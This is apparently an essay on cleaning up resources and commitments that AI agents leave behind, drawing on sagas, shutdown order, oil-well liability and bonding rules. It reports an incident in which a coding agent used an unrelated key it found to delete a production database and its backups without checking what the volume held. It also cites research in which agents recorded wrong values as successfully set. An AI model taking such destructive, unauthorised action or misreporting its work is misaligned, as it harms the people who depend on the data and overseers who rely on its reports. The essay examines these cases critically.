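Leases and ownership links remove what a task leaves behind, but sometimes a half-finished task needs reversing. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to do this for database operations that take hours and would block other users if they locked everything until the end. A saga divides the operation into smaller steps and pairs each with a compensating step that reverses its effect.

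If every step succeeds, the saga is complete. If it fails after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, ..., Tⱼ, then Cⱼ, ..., C₂, C₁

For the database move, the pairs might look like this:

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Create the bucket and its access key | Delete the bucket, then revoke the key |
| Schedule the nightly job | Delete the job |
| Promise the supplier a 12-month order | Ask the supplier to release the firm |
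| Switch customers to the new database | Switch them back |

If the firm has to abandon the move after the last step, the software runs the compensating steps from the bottom of the table up. This also removes the nightly job before the bucket, which is the safe order. These steps can fail too, so they should be safe to repeat.

A compensating step doesn't always undo the original action. The supplier may refuse to release the firm from the order, or may already have bought materials for it.

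Sagas also don't clean up after a task succeeds. In the original example the database move worked, so no compensating step would have run. To use a saga for cleanup, the software would have to mark the bucket, key and job as temporary when the agent creates them, and run their compensating steps even when the task succeeds.

Researchers have begun to adapt sagas to agents. Edward Chang and Longling Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) applies them to groups of language-model agents that plan together. It saves checkpoints and runs compensating steps when part of a plan fails. Other systems instead restore an agent's history and its environment together to an earlier point. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe such methods in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They work well in a sandbox, but they can't take back an email the supplier has already received.

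### Shutting down in the right order

All of this gets harder when an agent is still running or has passed work to other agents. Lu's design for test environments includes a procedure called coordinated shutdown. A controller finds all the work the agent started or delegated, cancels whatever is running or waiting, disables schedules and revokes access. A separate verifier then checks what is left.

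Stopping the agent first can cause trouble. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the controller has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If people rely on a service the agent runs, a trusted replacement has to take over first. Saved instructions also need attention, because another agent might read them later and restart the work.

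For the database move, a careful shutdown would go like this:

1. Use the register and the hosts' inventories to list everything the task created, including anything a second agent set up.
2. Transfer the new database to the firm, and make sure it doesn't depend on the agent's access.
3. Delete the nightly job's schedule, then let any copy in progress finish or stop it.
4. Compare the bucket with the new database, in case the job saved records that never reached it.
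5. Check whether anyone else reads the bucket. If not, block access for a week and then empty it.
6. Revoke the access key and delete its account.
7. Ask each host whether the job, the data and the key are really gone.
8. Give the promise to the employee, along with the emails about it.

Step 5 empties the bucket instead of deleting it because an empty bucket costs almost nothing and keeps strangers from registering its name. The firm can delete it later, once no program refers to it.

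Revoking the key comes near the end because the cleanup software may need it to get into the bucket and manage the job. If so, revoking it first would leave the software unable to compare the records, empty the bucket or delete the job, which may keep running every night under its own permissions. An administrator with separate access could still finish the cleanup, but only after noticing that it had stopped halfway.

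If a thief has the key, the firm should revoke it immediately, without waiting for the cleanup to finish, and let an administrator complete the work with a different login. Lu similarly says that the controller should stop dangerous activity at once and check afterwards.

Nobody can delete the promise, because the supplier is the other party to it. The firm can place the orders, negotiate a smaller deal, or ask to cancel, perhaps for a fee.

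An agent can make this easier by writing a deadline into the promise. An offer such as "We will order for 12 months if our purchasing manager confirms by Friday" works rather like a lease, since it lapses if nobody at the firm confirms it. A supplier might give a smaller discount for such an offer, but the firm wouldn't first learn of the order from an invoice.

### When cleanup destroys something people need

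If rules push agents to delete things, agents will sometimes delete the wrong ones. In April 2026 an agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account.

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding program Cursor, hit a problem with its credentials during a routine job in a test environment. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's host. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions.

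The volume held the live data, and Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so a single request deleted both. PocketOS's latest backup elsewhere was three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed that type of request to delay deletions.

The agent deleted the volume while trying to fix an error. It guessed, without checking, that the volume belonged only to the test environment, and a cleanup agent could easily make the same mistake. An ownership link would have shown that the volume didn't belong to the agent's task. A key limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have given PocketOS time to cancel it. The incident is also an example of harm from a leftover credential, since the agent used a key that someone had made for another purpose and left in a file.

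It is sensible to let an agent delete only what carries its own task's label, but this wouldn't prevent every accident. In the database example, a colleague might find the bucket and start using it for monthly reports. The bucket would still be labeled "temporary", and the agent that created it would have no information that anyone else depends on it. Step 5 in the shutdown list would catch this if the colleague had read the bucket recently, but it could miss a bucket used for a report that runs once a year.

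Oil regulators have a similar worry about sealing wells too early. Muehlenbachs thinks they give it too much weight, because the wells that restarted in her simulations added little production. When she simulated a higher cost for leaving wells idle, the number of producing wells rose by 5% to 6%, but total production over the 12 years rose by only 2%. Sealing most old wells too early would lose little, but a single storage bucket might hold all of a company's records, so rules for agents should give wrongful deletion much more weight.

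Cleaning up the agent's own history can also backfire. Software that shortens or repairs an agent's context often removes the agent's mistakes, on the theory that they are distracting. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when a mistake is removed from the history but its effects remain.

In their first experiment, the researchers took 319 cases in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. They froze each task at that point, edited the history in different ways, and let another model continue. They measured how many of the next few entries the new model got right.

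| Edit to the history | Entries right afterwards |
|---|---|
| None, apart from harmless padding | 50% |
| Rewrite the mistake as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |
| Add a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Add a note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 66% |

Rewriting the history to include the correct answer did more harm than leaving the mistake alone, probably because the new model treated the entry as already fixed. But the note and the rewrite also differed in who seemed to be speaking and where the text appeared, so the experiment can't establish the cause.

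The second experiment used simulated everyday apps. An agent tried to change a database, and the researchers varied both the message it got back and whether the change had happened. When the change was missing, models completed 28% of tasks after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the change was present, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message. These figures combine two models, and six of the eight models tested clearly showed the same pattern.

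Pakhomov and colleagues created these mismatches on purpose, so the results don't show how often they happen in ordinary use. Some also arose naturally while the researchers were collecting cases for the first experiment. Of 1,074 runs that the agent declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the agent had recorded as successfully set.

Neither experiment involved leftover buckets or keys, but the lesson probably applies to them too. If a program deletes "created storage bucket" from an agent's history while the bucket still exists, a later agent has no reason to look for it. As with the register, the note should stay until the host confirms that the bucket is gone.

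### What should expire by default

The choice between automatic expiry and a human decision depends on what happens if something expires too early. An expired key stops a program from working until somebody issues a new one, but the only copy of a customer's records may be impossible to replace.

| Item | What should happen by default |
|---|---|
| Access keys and loosened permissions | Expire, after any cleanup that needs them |
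| Scheduled jobs and background programs | Stop at a set date, with a warning first if anyone relies on them |
| Rented servers with no data of their own | Expire |
| Temporary copies of data | Expire once somebody has confirmed that the original is complete |
| Data with no confirmed copy elsewhere | Block access if necessary, but have a person decide on deletion |
| Anything other people or programs now use | Hand over to a person who agrees to look after it |
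| Promises to other parties | Hand over before the agent finishes |

A host often can't tell whether a storage bucket holds a temporary copy or the only copy, so the agent's software should record this when it creates the bucket. If there is no record, it's safer to assume the data is unique. That will leave some useless buckets in place, and somebody will have to look at them.

If nobody responds to reminders about a key, it is safe to assume that nobody needs it any more, but the same assumption is risky for a promise or a unique set of records because the responsible person may just be on holiday or have left the firm. A handover should count as complete only when someone accepts it. Until then, reminders should go to the responsible person's manager, which works as long as the firm still has managers.

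## Who is liable when the owner changes, fails or cannot be found

Once the firm in the database example is insolvent, reminders about its storage bucket reach nobody. The employee and the manager have left, and the liquidator, who sells the firm's assets to pay its creditors, has never heard of the bucket. Governments have faced the same situation at wells and waste dumps and tried several rules for deciding who has to pay. The rules differ mainly in how far they extend liability to reach someone who can pay.

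### Only the current operator

Texas has close to the simplest rule. The company named on the state's latest transfer form has to plug the well, and the seller generally no longer has that duty once the state approves the transfer. The regulator only has to look up one name, and sellers don't have to worry for decades about how later owners treat their old wells.

If the duty to plug a well passes to whoever buys it, a company can get rid of the duty by finding a buyer who can't carry it out. Suppose an old well will earn another $30,000 after running costs, and plugging it will then cost $50,000. To a large company that expects to pay for the plugging, the well is worth minus $20,000. To a small company that would lose only a $5,000 bond by walking away, it is worth $25,000. Both companies gain even if the large one gives the well away, and the public is left with $45,000 of the plugging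 bill.

Economists call the small company judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Other sales look the same from the outside but are harmless. If the small company has lower overheads and would earn $60,000 from the well, for example, it can pay for the plugging and still make $10,000.

### What happens to wells after a sale

In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) looked for signs of both explanations in records of hundreds of thousands of wells from 1992 to 2023. The wells were in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas, which together produce about 45% of American oil and gas. These states' records show a well's past operators as well as its latest one.

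About 10% of wells changed operator in a typical year. Excluding internal reorganizations and large mergers, the rate was 8%, or roughly one sale every 13 years for the average well. Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) puts the number of transfers in the four states at 20,000 to 30,000 a year.

The researchers estimated each well's future revenue from its rate of decline, prices and other factors. A well at the 25th percentile of revenue was about 2 percentage points more likely to change hands in a given year than one at the 75th, a large difference when the average is 8%. The most valuable quarter of wells tended to go to buyers larger than the seller, and the rest to smaller ones.

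They then followed wells that companies sold after age 15. They adjusted for each well's production history, age and depth, among other things. Among wells that no longer produced, sold ones were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of the study, charts the gap by size of company. The approximate figures below are percentage points, compared with a well that a large company kept:

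| Original owner | Kept the well | Sold it to a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | 0 | −9 |
| Medium company | −3 | −9 |
| Small company | −4 | −13 |

The last row is a little odd because sales between small companies are associated with a much bigger gap, even though the buyer and seller are in the same size group. The buyers may be the weakest of the small companies, or small companies may sell each other wells that are bad in ways the data don't capture.

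Some of the evidence fits the innocent explanation. Sold wells were more likely to be producing, as they would be if buyers had lower running costs, although their total output was about the same. But lower running costs don't explain why buyers plug fewer of the wells that have stopped producing. In Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage says the analysis doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of a sale, since companies choose which wells to sell.

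California's AB 1167 law requires the buyer of a low-producing well to guarantee the full cost of cleanup. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies fossil fuel finances, found that transfers of these wells then fell substantially. Before the law, about 60% of transferred wells weren't producing at the end of the year of the transfer, and the average buyer was less than half the seller's size. Many of those sales apparently made sense only if the buyer could avoid the cleanup bill. Some honest buyers may also have dropped out because small companies pay more to borrow.

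Forgotten storage buckets earn nothing, so nobody will buy them the way small companies buy old wells. But a company could try to avoid liability by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with almost no assets, or by selling its new database to a solvent buyer and leaving the old cloud account in a shell company that soon dissolves.

### Former owners too

In federal waters, a company that sells an offshore lease stays liable for removing the wells and platforms that were there while it held the lease, but not anything that later owners add. Current and former owners are jointly and severally liable for the work they share, so the government can demand all of it from any one of them.

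Apache sold its shallow-water business in the Gulf of Mexico to Fieldwood Energy in 2013, and Fieldwood went bankrupt in 2020. Under the rule, regulators ordered Apache to decommission some of the sites it had sold, and Apache recorded a liability of about $1.2 billion.

This rule gives sellers good reason to check a buyer's finances and ask for security. But it also makes them bear the risk of bad maintenance by a company they don't control, possibly for decades, which seems unfair. And the rule doesn't help if every earlier owner is gone too.

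California has a similar rule for wells on land. If the current operator can't pay, the state can turn to the previous one, and then to the one before that, with an exception for older sales. But the company that operates a well can be sold without the operator changing. PBS SoCal's *Big Oil Companies Are Selling Their Wells* reports that Shell and ExxonMobil agreed to sell a German asset manager more than 23,000 California wells, which they owned through a joint venture called Aera Energy. Aera is still the operator on record after a sale like this, so the state would probably never reach Shell or ExxonMobil by going back through previous operators.

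For agents, a rule like the offshore one would depend on creation dates. If a firm transfers its cloud account to a buyer who later fails, the firm should be liable only for the buckets its own agents created. Without a register, it may be impossible to tell which buckets those are.

### Superfund

The broadest rule is in the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) of 1980, usually called Superfund after the cleanup fund it created. The law covers hazardous waste but excludes oil and natural gas, so it rarely applies to wells.

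Liability under Superfund is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It is also retroactive, and a company can owe money for dumping that was legal at the time. It is usually joint and several, unless a company can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Four classes of people can have to pay:

| Class under Superfund | Closest match in the database example |
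|---|---|
| Current owner or operator of the site | The firm, which holds the account, and perhaps the host, which owns the machines |
| Owner or operator at the time of disposal | The firm, or an earlier holder of the account |
| Anyone who arranged for the disposal | The firm, through its employee's request |
| Transporter who chose the site | Whoever answers for the agent's choice of where to put the copy |

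The transporter is the most relevant party for agents, because the agent chose the storage bucket much as a transporter might choose a disposal site. An agent can't pay, so a law of this kind would need to specify whether the developer or the deployer is liable in its place.

Suppose a cleanup costs $10 million. Company A caused 10% of the harm, B caused 30%, and C, which is bankrupt, caused 60%. If each company owes only its own share, the government collects $4 million and has to cover the other $6 million. Under joint and several liability, it can collect all $10 million from A. A can then sue B, and a court might divide C's share between them in proportion to their own, so that A pays $2.5 million and B pays $7.5 million, each two and a half times its own share.

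These liability rules give everyone a strong reason to be careful about waste and to investigate land before buying it. They also create a lot of work for lawyers. In a 1992 RAND study, Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon found that transaction costs, mostly from disputes over coverage and defending policyholders, made up about 88% of what insurers spent on these claims, compared with 21% for the large industrial firms they studied. Congress has since added protections for some very small contributors and for buyers who investigate a site first.

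The courts have also narrowed the rule. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railroads had leased land to a chemical distributor that later went out of business. The Supreme Court held the railroads liable for only 9% of the cleanup cost, because there was a reasonable basis for dividing it, and found that Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals, owed nothing. That left governments with most of the bill. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the court held that a parent company isn't liable just because it owns the subsidiary that polluted, so a thinly funded subsidiary can still protect its owner.

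### What bankruptcy does to the duty

If the responsible company is bankrupt, bankruptcy law determines how much of its duty survives. American law lets a bankruptcy trustee abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the trustee of Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, tried to abandon two contaminated sites. One had received more than 400,000 gallons of oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. At the other, the trustee had removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system.

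The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that a bankruptcy trustee can't abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. It called this a narrow exception to the trustee's power to abandon property, and lower courts have disagreed about how imminent the danger must be. The court didn't settle who gets paid first when there isn't enough money for everyone. In 1998 a federal appeals court let Texas recover the cost of plugging a bankrupt company's wells ahead of ordinary creditors, but a bank with a claim on specific assets would usually still be paid from those assets before the state.

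Canada went further in the *Redwater* case (2019). Redwater Energy, a small Alberta oil company, owed its bank about C$5 million when it failed. The trustee kept the company's 17 most productive wells and their equipment, and disowned the rest. It planned to sell the good wells, pay the bank and leave the others to Alberta's orphan fund. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this plan five to two. It held that the regulator was enforcing a public duty, not collecting a debt as a creditor, so the estate had to use its assets for cleanup before paying the bank.

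Lenders can respond to *Redwater* by checking a company's cleanup duties before they lend, which is probably the ruling's most useful effect. They may also refuse to lend to companies with many old wells, and so push some of them into failure sooner. The ruling changes who gets a failed company's remaining assets but doesn't add to them, so a company with no assets still leaves its wells to the public.

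A storage bucket of customer records probably wouldn't meet the *Midlantic* test, because a possible data leak is very different from leaking PCBs. A closer precedent is the American rule for medical records. If a bankrupt hospital can't afford to store its patients' files, the trustee has to publish a notice, try to contact each patient, and wait a year. Then, if no federal agency agrees to take the files, the trustee destroys them so that nobody can recover them. This works only if the trustee knows the files exist, so it wouldn't help with a bucket missing from the firm's records.

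The promise to the supplier is easier to resolve. In an American liquidation, most unfinished contracts end automatically if the trustee doesn't take them on within 60 days. The supplier can claim damages, but it joins the ordinary creditors and will probably collect little.

### Promises that agents make

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person's review. Section 14 allows such a program to form a contract even if nobody was aware of what it did. Another section attributes an electronic act to a person if it was that person's act, and this is usually read to include the acts of a program the person uses. So the firm can't escape the 12-month order just by showing that nobody read the email.

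The law doesn't make every promise binding, because the supplier must still have accepted the offer and ordinary contract rules apply to the terms. The law is harder to apply when an agent exceeds its instructions. The drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow preset rules, though they noted that programs might one day act autonomously and that courts could adapt. The firm has a better argument that it isn't bound if the supplier knew the agent had permission only to move a database.

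*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case on a company's liability for what its chatbot tells a customer. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy didn't allow that. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

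The Air Canada ruling was a small-claims decision in British Columbia, so other courts don't have to follow it. It concerned a misleading statement rather than a contract, and Air Canada was solvent and easy to find. It still supports holding a deployer responsible for what its system tells people.

### Harm that agents cause

Outside a contract, liability depends heavily on whether the harm is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property. Courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence cases because a single accident can cost thousands of people money. In 2015, for example, a gas storage well at Aliso Canyon, in Los Angeles, began leaking, and the leak lasted about four months. Residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't recover those losses in negligence.

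Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law removes only that defence, so the injured person still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law doesn't change the rule on economic loss.

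The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Pure economic loss and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. In the database example, the supplier and the firm could not claim under the directive, and customers whose records leak could claim only if the leak also caused one of the listed harms. Those customers would do better under EU data protection law, which lets them claim mainly against the firm and in some cases against the host.

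The SAFE AI Act would increase developers' liability by making them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It isn't law. Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to December 2, 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), published two weeks earlier, Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments.

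| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who may have to pay | Pure economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA section 14 | In force in 49 states | Person using the agent | Covered, through contract damages |
| *Moffatt* | Small-claims decision | Deployer | Covered in that case |
| AB 316 | In force in California | Developer, modifier or user | Left to existing law, which often excludes it |
| EU directive | Applies to new products after December 9 | Manufacturer and some sellers | Not covered |
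| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer | Not addressed in Hashim and colleagues' summary |

It is also unclear how the liability clause applies to what an agent leaves behind. A storage bucket that the agent created on purpose and never deleted might not count as an "unintended action". If a thief copies the records eight months later, someone would have to decide whether the model acted against the customers at all.

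Other proposals in Congress assign liability differently. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, even those who took reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Senator Josh Hawley's plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. That split is sensible for hacking cases, but it may not cover a forgotten storage bucket, which is more likely to result from carelessness than recklessness.

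Legal experts disagree about how much new law agents need. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Gabriel Weil, a law professor who warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". At a hearing that Roll Call covered, Paul Ohm of Georgetown said that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, though he also wants strict liability for developers. The gap Weil describes exists mainly because crimes such as hacking require proof of intent. Leftovers more often raise questions of negligence, contract and data protection, which existing law covers better as long as the firm is solvent.

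### Four tests

These rules reflect four different ideas about who should be responsible. The first is that whoever created the thing should deal with it, as with the offshore driller. The second is that responsibility belongs to whoever controls it now, as in the rule for current operators. The third is that it belongs to whoever benefited, which is part of the case against a company that sold a well after taking most of its oil. The fourth, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is that whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply should bear the cost.

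While the firm is solvent, most of the tests point to it:

| Item | Who created it | Who controlled it | Who benefited | Who could prevent harm most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | The firm's agent, using the developer's model | The firm, though the host could block access | The firm, and the host through its fees | Whoever supplies the agent's software, by requiring an end date |
| Access key | The same agent | The firm, though the host could revoke it | The firm | The host, by making keys expire by default |
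| Nightly job | The same agent | The firm | The firm, and the host if it charged for the job | The developer or the firm, by having the agent set an end date |
| Promise | The same agent | The firm and the supplier | The firm through the discount, the supplier through the sale | The firm, by limiting what the agent may promise |

The user here is unlikely to bear much of the liability, because they started the task as an employee acting for the firm, and an employer is normally liable for what its staff do at work. Someone who runs an agent at home is both user and deployer.

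The creation test is hard to apply to agents because two parties could be considered the creator. The firm gave the agent its task and access, while the developer's training shaped the agent's decision to use a storage bucket and not delete it. The distinction between firm and developer is less clear when the firm retrains the model. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the proposed AI LEAD Act would count anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product as a developer.

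The benefit test works better for wells than for abandoned databases. Landowners may have earned large royalties from the oil, while the host in the database example may have earned $16 over eight months. That amount is no guide to how much the host should pay if the records of 10,000 customers leak.

The prevention test needs an estimate of costs. Suppose the agent creates a bucket that everyone will otherwise forget, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that costs customers $20,000. The expected harm is $20. Here are three made-up ways to prevent it:

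| Who acts | What they do | Cost per bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Spends an hour searching the cloud account, at $40 an hour | $40 |
| Host | Deletes any bucket that nobody renews, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying data worth $50,000 | $5 |
| Agent's software | Asks the employee for an end date when it creates the bucket, which takes a minute | $0.67 |

Making the employee search costs more than the harm it prevents. Having the software ask the question is the best choice by far, but it isn't obvious who is responsible for that. The software around the model may come from the developer, the deployer or another company, as Cursor's did in the PocketOS case. The best choice also depends on the numbers. For example, the host's $5 cost could fall a lot if it blocks access for a month before deleting anything.

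### After the firm fails

Insolvency changes who can act, although it doesn't change who created the leftovers:

| Item | Developer | Deployer, now run by a liquidator | User | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | Normally has no access | Can delete it, after finding it | May remember the move | Can block access or delete, without knowing who needs it |
| Access key | Normally has no access | Can revoke it | May know what used it | Can revoke it |
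| Nightly job | Normally has no access | Can stop it | May know why it exists | Can stop it if it runs there |
| Promise | Isn't a party to it | Can let it lapse | Can explain it | Can't cancel it |

The control test now points to the liquidator, which has legal control of the bucket, and to the host, which has practical control. If the liquidator closes the case without finding the bucket, only the host is left. The creation test points to the developer, the only solvent party that helped create the bucket. But the developer can't delete the bucket, so it could only pay for the damage.

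Prevention is harder to apply as a basis for liability after the failure. Preventing the leak would have cost least when the agent created the bucket, and a court can't go back to that point. But the prospect of paying later can still influence what developers and hosts do now. A liability rule may need to require one party to stop the harm and another to pay.

EU data protection law already requires a host to delete or return the personal data it holds for a customer when its service to that customer ends. The customer chooses between the two, but nobody can make that choice if the customer no longer exists.

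### Objections to each choice

The deployer is the obvious party to hold liable because it chooses the agent's task and permissions, but it is least able to pay after it fails, which is when the storage bucket becomes orphaned. The well study suggests that holding deployers liable may also attract weak companies, since a firm with too little money to pay a court judgment can run agents without paying for the damage they leave. Some deployers would be careful anyway, because a leak would lose them customers long before it reached a court.

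Making the user liable would be unfair to an employee who never learned that the bucket existed. It could also give employees a reason to keep quiet about leftovers they find, since they might have to pay for them. A serious leak could cost a consumer more than they own.

Developers can change how every copy of a model behaves, so liability would give them a good reason to train agents to clean up. The main problem is that the developer doesn't choose what an agent can access. Two firms can give the same model the same task, but one gives it a key to a single folder and the other gives it a key to everything. If the developer pays in both cases, the second firm has little reason to be careful, and its careful competitors help cover the cost through higher prices. In the PocketOS case, making the developer pay for everything would have given PocketOS no reason to limit its keys and the host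 no reason to store backups separately.

Under a model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with each one's share based on how much it contributed. The bill would void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses, so a small firm could not sign away its rights in the developer's terms of service. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make leading developers strictly liable. Both bills leave the parties to argue over shares, as under Superfund, which for a forgotten bucket could easily cost more than the damage. Neither bill helps when nobody can tell which model created the bucket.

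The host usually outlasts its customers and can switch things off, which is a reason to make it liable. But a host that had to pay for leaks would want to know what was in each bucket, and it could only find out reliably by looking, so customers would lose the privacy they pay for. The host would also have a reason to delete anything doubtful, especially if its contract protected it from claims over lost data.

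Superfund had a similar problem with banks. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable if it had enough influence to affect how a borrower handled waste, even if it never used that influence. Lenders worried that any involvement with a polluted site would make them responsible for it. In 1996 Congress clarified that a lender is generally not liable unless it actually takes part in managing the site. Hosts might likewise avoid checking for abandoned buckets if they were liable whenever they could have acted. A narrower duty would be to block public access when someone reports a problem and to keep the data for a fixed time. That would avoid most of the surveillance, but it wouldn't address buckets that nobody reports.

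## Financial assurance: money set aside before work begins

A court can order the firm in the database example to pay for a leak, but the firm has no money left by the time anyone sues. Financial assurance secures the money in advance, while the firm is still solvent. It can be a bond, a deposit, an insurance policy or a trust. Oil-producing states have required it for decades, usually in amounts far below the cost of cleanup.

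### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 paper by the economist Steven Shavell, analyzes the incentives of companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a firm with $10,000 runs an agent that has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. Spending $2,000 on precautions would halve that chance, preventing $5,000 of expected harm. But the firm can't lose more than its $10,000, so the precautions would reduce its own expected loss by only about $500, and it doesn't buy them.

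The firm will also take on too much risky work, because other people bear most of the risk. It has little reason to buy liability insurance, since the premiums would mostly cover harm it could never have paid for itself. Raising the damages a court can award doesn't change the incentives of a firm that couldn't pay them. Requiring the firm to put up money before it starts, or to find someone who will, does help.

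### Ways to guarantee the money

Regulators accept several kinds of assurance:

| Type | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | The operator pays a premium to a company that guarantees a fixed sum | The company may refuse small or risky operators |
| Cash deposit or equivalent | The operator hands over cash, Treasury securities or a bank's letter of credit | It can tie up money for decades |
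| Insurance | An insurer pays if a listed event happens | The policy may exclude the event or lapse |
| Trust | The operator pays into a separate fund over time | The operator may fail before the fund is full |
| Self-bond | The operator shows healthy accounts and promises to pay | The promise is worth least when it's needed |

Unlike an insurer, the company that issues a surety bond (the surety) normally expects the operator to repay anything it pays out. The surety therefore has good reason to check the operator's finances first, and it may ask for collateral. Texas also accepts insurance for plugging a particular well. *Section 91.104* of the Texas Natural Resources Code requires the policy to name the state as its owner and contingent beneficiary.

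### When walking away pays

An operator that cares only about money will abandon its wells if:

cleanup cost > bond + other assets at risk + value of future business

The last term is the profit a company would give up if it lost its licence or reputation. It is enormous for a large oil company, which is why large companies rarely abandon wells outright, but it may be close to zero for the last owner in a chain of sales.

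Suppose an operator has 100 wells that each cost $30,000 to plug, the midpoint of the $20,000 to $40,000 range that Oil & Gas Watch gives for Texas. Plugging them all would cost $3 million, but the Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* section lets an operator of this size cover every well with a single $250,000 bond. The operator therefore saves money by abandoning the wells unless it would lose at least $2.75 million in other assets and future business.

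The blanket bond comes to $2,500 a well for this operator's 100 wells. It would be only $250 a well for an operator with 1,000, because the total bond stays the same. If the operator adds a 101st well, the cleanup bill rises by $30,000 but the bond does not increase. If it then plugs one of the 101 wells, it pays $30,000 and gets none of the bond back.

The inequality assumes the bond is the operator's own money, as it is with a cash deposit. With a surety bond, the surety pays the state the $250,000, then tries to recover it from the operator. An operator with nothing left can't repay the surety, so it loses only whatever collateral the surety took.

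Bonds also fall short of cleanup costs in practice. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of the 13 states it compared, bonds were below the average amount the state had spent on plugging orphaned wells. Bonds covered only a sixth of cleanup costs in Texas in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021), and would cover 18% of the cost of plugging New Mexico's orphaned wells.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

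Even a bond that doesn't cover the cleanup can change which companies stay in business. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a June 2001 Texas law that made every oil and gas operator post a bond or an equivalent. A 1991 rule had been only partial.

The requirement began in March 2002, but it didn't reach everyone at once. Texas operators renew their licences once a year, each in a month that the state assigns, and an operator needed a bond only from its first renewal after the start date. One company might need a bond in March 2002 and its neighbor not until February 2003. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies with and without bonds in the same month, when both faced the same oil price. Boomhower, in the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, found no sign that companies had manipulated their renewal dates, or that companies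 with different renewal months differed in output or number of leases. (A lease here is the right to drill on a piece of land.)

Many small companies left rather than post a bond. The table shows the share of operators that left the industry in each year, counted from March to February:

| Size of operator | Year before the rule | Year the rule took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
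| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All operators | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

After adjusting for prices, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. The smallest fifth of operators earned less than about $27,000 a year, so even a modest premium would have been a serious expense.

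Although a wave of small companies left, departing companies orphaned fewer wells once the rule was fully in force. The number fell from about 16 wells a month to about 3, and from about 0.08 wells to 0.025 for each lease they had operated. With companies weighted by their number of leases, the drop was 65% overall and 76% among the smallest four fifths.

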